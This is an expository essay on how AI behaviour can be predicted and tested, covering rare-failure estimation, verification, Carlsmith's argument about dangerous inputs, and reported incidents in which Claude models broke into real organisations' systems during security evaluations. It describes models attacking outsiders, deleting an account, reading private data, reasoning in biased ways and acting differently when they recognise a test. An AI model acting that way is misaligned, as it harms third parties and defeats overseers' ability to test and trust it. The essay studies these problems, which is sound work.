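The reward-based theories add a mechanism for learning, which does let them predict something. Take two copies of DQN that play identically, one frozen and one still learning, and suppose both value opening the door at its full 100 points. The designers then change the game so that opening the door loses 100 points. The frozen copy will keep fetching the key and opening the door for as long as it runs. In the learning copy, the first opening after the change produces an error of −200, which lowers the estimate to 0. The second lowers it to −50, which gives that copy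 reason to leave the door shut.

Similarly, an engineer who knew what drove chatbot B's learning could estimate how its next round of training would change it if its raters started to reward bluntness. To predict what B will tell the restaurant owner tomorrow, she would still have to find out what its current weights make it do.

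## A network whose every output is fixed but cannot all be known

What chatbot B's current weights would make it tell the restaurant owner is already settled, even if nobody has looked. The only element of chance is the choice among likely tokens, which the program makes with a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed. Anyone who has the weights, the exact prompt and the seed can compute the whole reply, and will get the same reply every time. (In practice, rounding errors can vary with the order in which a chip adds numbers, but engineers can fix the order.)

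Claims about what a person would have said are much less definite. Suppose the owner wonders what his sister would have told him if he had asked her last Tuesday. Her answer may depend on how she had slept, who else was in the room and how he put the question, and "if he had asked her" specifies none of these. Nobody can return her to that Tuesday and ask her. But an engineer can restore a conversation with B exactly, change one word and run it again without changing B's weights.

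A question about B can still be vague if it doesn't specify how the owner words his request. He could word it in millions of ways, and B has a definite reply to each one for each seed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Once someone specifies the possible wordings and the probability of each, there is an exact rate at which B would call the owner's plan sound.

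That rate may take too much computation to find, but that doesn't mean there is no fact about what it is. The two engineers had a different problem, because they agreed on everything the chatbot would do but disagreed about which of its replies were lapses. Someone with unlimited computing power could list every reply that B could ever give, and the list would show whether B would praise the plan but not which replies were lapses. Even Carnap, in his verificationist years, could have accepted a claim about B's reply to an untried prompt, since anyone can test it by running that prompt, though nobody can run every prompt.

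### Counting the inputs

The network that learned four-digit addition has 100 million possible inputs, and a computer that ran a million of them a second could test them all in under two minutes. According to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, there are about 10 to the power 430 million ways to assign one of the 19,999 possible answers to each sum. After testing every input, the tester would know which of these assignments the network computes.

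A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. If a billion computers had each run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much, because even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, or about 10³⁰¹.

### What a million clean tests establish

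Testers therefore have to sample. Let *p* be the share of uses in which a model fails. The chance that *n* independent tests all go well is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This equals 5% when *pn* = ln 20, which is about 3. So if *n* tests turn up no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

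After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be three in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

The bound assumes that the tests are a random sample from the same distribution as the real uses. It also averages over all conversations. If only three conversations in a million are with people about to risk their savings, B could mislead every one of them without exceeding the bound.

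Trying each prompt once can also give a false impression, because the model's replies vary. Angell and colleagues tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers let it pick tokens at random according to their probabilities and collected 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

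### Proof for every input at once

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs without running any of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged (on) and turn a negative number into 0 (off). Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the rest of the calculation is only multiplying by fixed numbers and adding, and a standard method can quickly determine whether any input would break a given rule. But *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

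Their smallest example has one input, *x*, and two units, and its output always equals its input:

max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*.

Two units have four combinations of on and off, but *x* and −*x* can't both be positive, so one can rule out the case in which both units are on. Katz and colleagues' program saves time by delaying the choice between on and off for each unit as long as possible, and often the choice is never needed.

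They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. They proved several rules, including that the system never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby and on a collision course.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof concerns the worst case, which the aircraft networks evidently were not. Researchers are still extending the approach, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which people mostly use for images. But a large language model has millions of units and more complicated operations between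 them.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what is to be proved. Engineers can state the rule about aircraft as inequalities between distances, speeds and angles, but nobody has defined flattery that precisely. Someone could define it as whatever a second language model labels as flattery, much as Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining buggy code. The proof would then have to cover both networks, and its conclusion about flattery would be only as reliable as the second model's labels.

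### Estimating what sampling misses

Estimating how rare a failure is requires less than proving that it never happens. But Wu and Hilton point out that *n* random samples are uninformative about events much rarer than 1/*n*. The samples will almost always contain no such events, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

They tested alternatives on small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of a given kind, such as Python code or Spanish words. For each kind, they picked tokens a model would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

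Their more successful methods used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common in the test and then corrects the estimate to match. Suppose that a model fails only when the prompt contains a word that occurs in one prompt in a million. A tester could write prompts in which the word appears half the time, or 500,000 times its normal rate. If the model fails on 30% of these prompts, its real failure rate is 0.3/500,000, or six in ten million. A few hundred prompts are enough to estimate this, but the tester has to know the word or search for it. Wu and Hilton's programs searched by calculating which changes to the input would make the target token more likely.

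They also tried a method that doesn't need to find a triggering input. It splits the network's final internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. It treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other.

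Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searching for inputs often finds none that produce the rarest tokens, so the estimate is zero. This error is especially bad for safety because it makes the network look safer than it is. They propose reaching the rare event in stages. If one example in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for eight thresholds, the probability is (1/10)⁸, or one in 100 million. At each stage, their program discards the examples that fall short and makes variations on the rest. It varies the network's internal activity instead of the text, so its accuracy depends on how well it models the activity that real prompts produce. In tests on small models, it was often the most accurate method, but the recombining method did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates,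 because that method tends to overestimate.

Importance sampling also works on ordinary chat models. Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, much as Chen and colleagues made models more sycophantic. Angell's team corrected for the change afterward and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. To estimate rates of sycophancy, they needed only about a twentieth of the usual number. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model and keep shifting effort to the unfinished replies that look most likely to end badly.

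An engineer could use such methods to estimate, with fairly little compute, how often B would flatter the owner in response to a particular prompt. She would still have to choose the prompt, and she would need to know what kind of failure to look for, because an altered model helps only if it makes that failure more common.

### Reading probabilities from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability, but someone who knew the structure could measure each condition separately, with about three million runs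 in all.

This shortcut is reliable only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose they had a common cause, such as a sign in the prompt that nobody was monitoring the system. They might then nearly always occur together, making the true probability close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A hidden goal could be such a common cause, and an estimate that overlooked it would be too low in the case where accuracy matters most.

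So far the Center has succeeded with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. They start with the average and spread of the inputs and calculate how these, and the correlations between units, change from layer to layer. This lets them estimate the network's average output without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that, with about as much computation as *N* samples take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%.

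Training creates more complex dependencies between units, which this method doesn't track. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to improve on the method in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The Center acknowledged there that the method breaks down as networks get deeper and that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". Paul Christiano, who returned to run the Center in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the only way he can find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem is to run it. He thinks an explanation of the model's success exists in principle, but gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

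Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find every hidden behavior, even with full access to a network's weights.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Developers can also try to predict rare failures from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a given bad reply, even if the model never gave that reply during the test. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that one prompt in *n* reaches, then −log *Q*(*n*) falls by roughly the same factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten.

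As a made-up example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold step, one prompt in 10,000 should have at least a 10^(−2.67) chance, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should have at least a 10^(−1.78) chance, or 1.7%. The bad reply would probably not appear in a test with 1,000 prompts, but it probably would in a deployment with millions.

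Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast whether Claude models would give out information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

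The forecasts never covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A billion uses a day is a million times as many as 1,000 test prompts, so the same curve would have to hold far beyond that range. The method also assumes that the worst prompts are extreme versions of prompts already in the sample. If a chatbot helps its users unless they mention a certain town, and no test prompt mentions that town, the near misses contain no information about how the chatbot responds when a user mentions it.

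### Next year's news

A chatbot's tokens can spell out any text, so next year's news stories are among its possible inputs. If a new tax makes small restaurants unprofitable next spring, and the owner pastes the announcement into his conversation with B, B's present weights already determine the reply. But testers can't include an announcement in their tests before anyone has written it. Faster computers would let them run more prompts, but they still wouldn't know which ones people will send.

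The 3/*n* bound doesn't help here either, because nobody can draw a random sample from next year's conversations. Jones and colleagues note that a small trial with real users makes the test prompts more realistic but doesn't deal with changes over time. People may start using a model for new purposes or learn to get around its safeguards. A model could also use news from after its training, among other signs, to tell real use from a test.

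Wu and Hilton suggest a partial remedy. Testers could choose a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything that might come up, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe over the whole distribution. The probabilities could be extremely small. A text generator that gave each token of the tax announcement a one-in-ten chance would produce a particular 1,000-token announcement with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The relevant probability would be much larger if many other announcements had the same effect on B, but Wu and Hilton's own tests went down only to 10⁻⁹. They add that "catastrophe" would need a very strict definition, because a harmless model might meet a loose one by accident somewhere in such a wide distribution.

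### Beyond a single reply

B's reply is fully fixed only once its input is fixed. If B can search the web, its next input includes whatever a website returns, and the website may change overnight. Suppose the owner asks B to research his plan and B looks up reviews of his restaurant. B's weights determine what it would write after reading good reviews or bad ones, but not which reviews customers have posted.

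An agent that takes 100 steps, with ten possible results at each step, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories from one starting prompt. Small failure rates also add up. If each step independently has a three-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Real steps aren't independent, because one mistake can lead to others. Wu and Hilton consider long chains of actions the real worry, but their experiments cover only a single token.

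Memory makes the agent's past part of its input. Two copies of B with identical weights could give the owner different advice if one had saved a note that he gets upset at criticism. Other agents make the input harder to predict, especially if they adapt to what B does, as the two mice did when they watched each other near the cheese. An engineer who had all the programs, memories and seeds could in principle compute what a closed group of agents would do, but not what a group that also dealt with people would do.

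Further training changes the rule. A complete list of B's replies would be out of date after one update, and the new replies would depend partly on ratings people had not yet given when the list was made.

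## Behavior under conditions too dangerous to create

Testers can find out what chatbot B would tell the restaurant owner without risking his savings. If a tester types the owner's message, B receives exactly the tokens it would have received from him. The harm would come only after B replies, so its absence doesn't affect what B says.

The danger is much harder to leave out of a test when a system acts in the world over many steps. Suppose an AI agent runs the control software of a power grid and could damage the grid beyond repair. How it behaves may depend on meter readings, messages from staff and the results of its own commands. Testers can simulate all of these, but they may get something wrong. Connecting the agent to the real grid would give it the right inputs, but could cause a blackout.

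In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith discusses the extreme case, in which an AI system has a real chance of taking control from humanity. He calls such a situation a dangerous input and any other a safe input. Developers have to produce good behavior on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones, and if they fail, they can't try another method. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

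Smashing a glass to see whether it is fragile destroys the glass, but engineers can copy a network's weights exactly, test the copy, delete it and still have the original. Given the same inputs, the copy has the same policy as the original. Testing is still limited because creating the condition could itself cause harm, and the system may not respond to a staged condition as it would to the real one.

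### Warheads without explosions

The United States faces a similar limit with its nuclear weapons. It stopped testing them underground in 1992, according to Sandia Lab News, which is published by one of the national laboratories that assess the weapons. A law in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021) sets up a program to ensure that they are safe, secure and reliable without such tests. Every year the directors of three laboratories report on whether the weapons meet that standard.

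The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, bases this judgment on inspections of existing warheads, new experiments, and simulations that draw on data from past underground explosions (NNSA, 2022). For some flight tests, engineers replace the nuclear package with instruments that transmit measurements. NNSA also reports that in 2024 scientists carried out a subcritical experiment, which stops short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and separately produced a record 5.2 megajoules of fusion energy in a laboratory.

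Los Alamos National Laboratory points out that the warheads are decades old, so its scientists still have to infer how age has changed them. But they know a great deal about the physics involved, can test many parts separately, and can check their simulations against past explosions.

AI developers have much less basis for predicting behavior they can't safely test. They have no theory that predicts from a large network's weights how it will behave in a new kind of situation. They can't test the part that would turn down a chance to do harm, because they don't know whether the network has such a part. They also have no record of earlier systems accepting or rejecting chances to take over the world. If one system rejected such a chance, that would be some evidence that its developers' methods work, but the next system would have different weights and might behave differently.

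Engineers can learn from the flight tests of a warhead without its nuclear package because the parts they are testing should work much as they would with the package in place. An AI system, however, may behave differently once testers remove the danger, because any sign that the danger is missing is part of its input. A scheming system would also use those signs to mislead the testers. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith remarks that a nuclear plant may be hard to make safe, but it isn't trying to be unsafe.

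### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

One can set out Carlsmith's argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers will at some point give AI systems real options to cause irreversible harm, and will rely on the systems to reject them.
2. Nobody can observe directly how a system responds to such an option without risking the harm.
3. Developers' direct evidence about the system's behavior will therefore come from safe inputs.
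4. Dangerous inputs differ from safe ones, and the system's behavior may depend on the difference.

So good behavior on safe inputs is not enough to justify relying on the system. Developers also need to know how its behavior carries over to dangerous inputs, and they need to be right the first time.

Developers partly control whether the first premise holds, since they could refuse to give any system such options. Carlsmith thinks restricting a system's options should be part of any safety plan, but this gets harder as systems improve. An ordinary internet connection, which is a safe input for a system that can't break into anything, may be dangerous for one that can.

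The fourth premise is only that behavior *may* change, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why it might. A system that never stole in tests, because stealing there always involved breaking a lock, might steal when it meets an electronic lock it can open without breaking. A person may sincerely believe he would never take a bribe as president, then take one in office. Carlsmith also thinks a grab for power is more likely than a random failure, such as suddenly worshipping a spaghetti monster, because power is useful for many goals.

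The conclusion doesn't imply that the system will cause harm. People often rely on one another in situations that have never come up. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, though Bob has never had the chance. He bases this on Bob's past behavior, what people are generally like, and Bob's wish to stay out of prison. Developers can test an AI in far more situations than anyone could test Bob in. But few people would consider such evidence enough to let Bob decide whether to take over the world, and AI systems may differ from Bob more than other people do.

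### Cats and football fans

Optimists reply that networks usually generalize well. Carlsmith himself offers much of this reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Image classifiers can identify cats in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, though they don't process images exactly as people do and some doctored pictures fool them. Like Belrose and Pope, he rejects the argument that so many functions fit the training data that no one can trust a network on other inputs.

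He also imagines an AI that has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. It can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but its developers have trained it not to. To check whether this training will carry over to Dolphins fans, they can leave fans of three other teams out of the training and see how the AI behaves with them. If it leaves the button alone each time, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

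This is a good test because the four groups of fans hardly differ in any way that should affect the button. But developers can't leave a few catastrophes out of training and then see how the AI behaves in them. They can see how it behaves when it has a chance to do a small harm, but, as Carlsmith acknowledges, the step from small harms to irreversible ones may introduce something new.

A system can generalize smoothly without generalizing as its developers intended. The coin agent did this when it ran past the coin, since it was doing what it had done on every training level. A classifier that mislabels one unfamiliar cat in a thousand is also still useful, but the same error rate is too high for a system whose errors do irreversible harm.

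The optimistic reply is strongest if the system can't distinguish safe inputs from dangerous ones. Carlsmith describes a case in which developers check only a random fraction of a system's work. Suppose they can block any harmful action in the part they check, so only the unchecked work is dangerous. If nothing in the system's input shows which part it is working on, its policy must be the same for both. The checked work is then a fair sample, so the usual bounds on rare failures apply and the fourth premise is false.

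### A simulation that was real

In 2026, some tests involved real danger by mistake. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In September, it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to find secret information in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual security safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

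Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organization's system but stopped when it recognized a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on its task, which had become impossible, but another configuration error prevented this. It then broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information.

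Anthropic found no attempt to conceal any of this and no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. These harms were also far smaller than the ones Carlsmith has in mind, but the models had real chances to harm outsiders and did so.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. There were at least two other explanations: the models might have been indifferent to whether the targets were real, or they might have cared somewhat but pursued their tasks recklessly. To compare these explanations, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the original records, changed what the models had just seen, and recorded what the models did next.

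| Reading | What it predicts | What Mythos 5 did in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Better evidence that the target is real should stop the model | At one decision point, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before |
| Indifference | Even certainty should not stop it | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time |
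| Recklessness | It should continue while there is doubt, but stop when there is none | It continued in many replays despite the doubt, and abandoned the original plan when there was none |

Recklessness is the best explanation, though Mythos 5 may also have held some mistaken belief. After the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to carry out its plan in 22% of replays, which suggests it was avoiding real harm but still pursuing the task. At another point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, which is still too high a risk of attacking strangers to justify continuing an exercise.

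Its stated belief was also suspiciously convenient. When the researchers showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real only about 1% of the time. So it could read the evidence correctly, but didn't while working on the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

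A dispositionalist needn't decide whether Mythos 5 "really" believed that it was in a simulation. It was disposed to say so, but it lacked other dispositions that usually go with a sincere belief, such as answering questions about the belief consistently. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described their question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

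The research model fits the first reading better, at least in part. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. But copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece judged 66% of it to be real, compared with 31% during the incident, so the model's reasoning was also biased. When the researchers added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always ended the task soon after its original target disappeared. This suggests having no such option contributed to the attack.

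Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of replays. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read public pages or user data. A direct instruction to stay out reduced it to zero. The model hardly ever raised the question of whether it had permission, though it could have checked.

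These distinctions matter for preventing future incidents. Clearer signs that a system is real might have stopped a model whose only mistake was believing it wasn't, but they would not have stopped Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded of the task's limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The replays are limited as evidence because they begin partway through a task, after the model has made many choices, and because other AI models graded most of the results. They still provide evidence about counterfactual behavior that the original records alone could not. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. They had never included the manifestation condition, which people created only by accident: a security exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and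 no solution within its limits.

### When the system responds to a test

Anthropic then tried to create the condition in a simulation. An automated tester put models into similar exercises and tried to draw out bad behavior. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. The two newer models did severe harm only in runs where they had described the environment as a simulation. These figures come from one kind of exercise, so they don't show how often models recognize tests in general. Gemini's shutdown result was similarly hard to interpret because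 Gemini suspected that the test was a trick.

The models in the simulated exercise were right that the environment was a simulation. The 31% for Opus 5 therefore measures how often it does harm in this simulation, which it can sometimes recognize as one. That figure doesn't establish what Opus 5 would do to a real company that it believed was real. It may be a better guide to what Opus 5 would do to a real company that it mistook for a simulated one, as the research model did.

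In these exercises, the models seem to have behaved worse when they recognized a test, apparently because they thought nobody could get hurt. The more common worry, which Anthropic also acknowledges, is that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test. Recognizing a test can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so testers can't correct for it by assuming that real behavior is always worse.

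Being careful whenever there are signs of a test is a different disposition from being careful in general, because different conditions trigger it. A system can have the first disposition without any plan to deceive. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a system that has picked up on features peculiar to its tests from one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different settings, though the two can behave identically within the tests. Smith and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One could check whether it gives up when the owner is plainly skeptical. A tester could similarly change who seems to be watching a model, or what the results seem to be for, and check whether the model adapts its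 behavior to the change.

Training may have made the problem worse. Many of the environments used to train Claude models are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will often be right. Anthropic suspects that this biases its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. It would be safer for them to behave carefully whether or not the situation is real. Anthropic has had some success with training tasks that are impossible by design and reward the model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 given more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. This is evidence for the optimists' view that good habits can spread to new situations, but the researchers measured the improvement in simulated situations too.

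Better staging would help, but some conditions are very hard to fake. Carlsmith mentions a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A system can check this claim instantly by multiplying the factors, and nobody can supply factors that pass the check without having factored the number. Carlsmith suggests that researchers might instead change what a system takes to be true by editing its internal activity, which would be more like causing a hallucination than building a film set.

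Anthropic used a simpler method with the research model, restarting it near the point where it had recognized a real company and writing into its reasoning that the situation was real. The model then backed off in every replay. When its reasoning was left unchanged, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, although the company was real in both cases.
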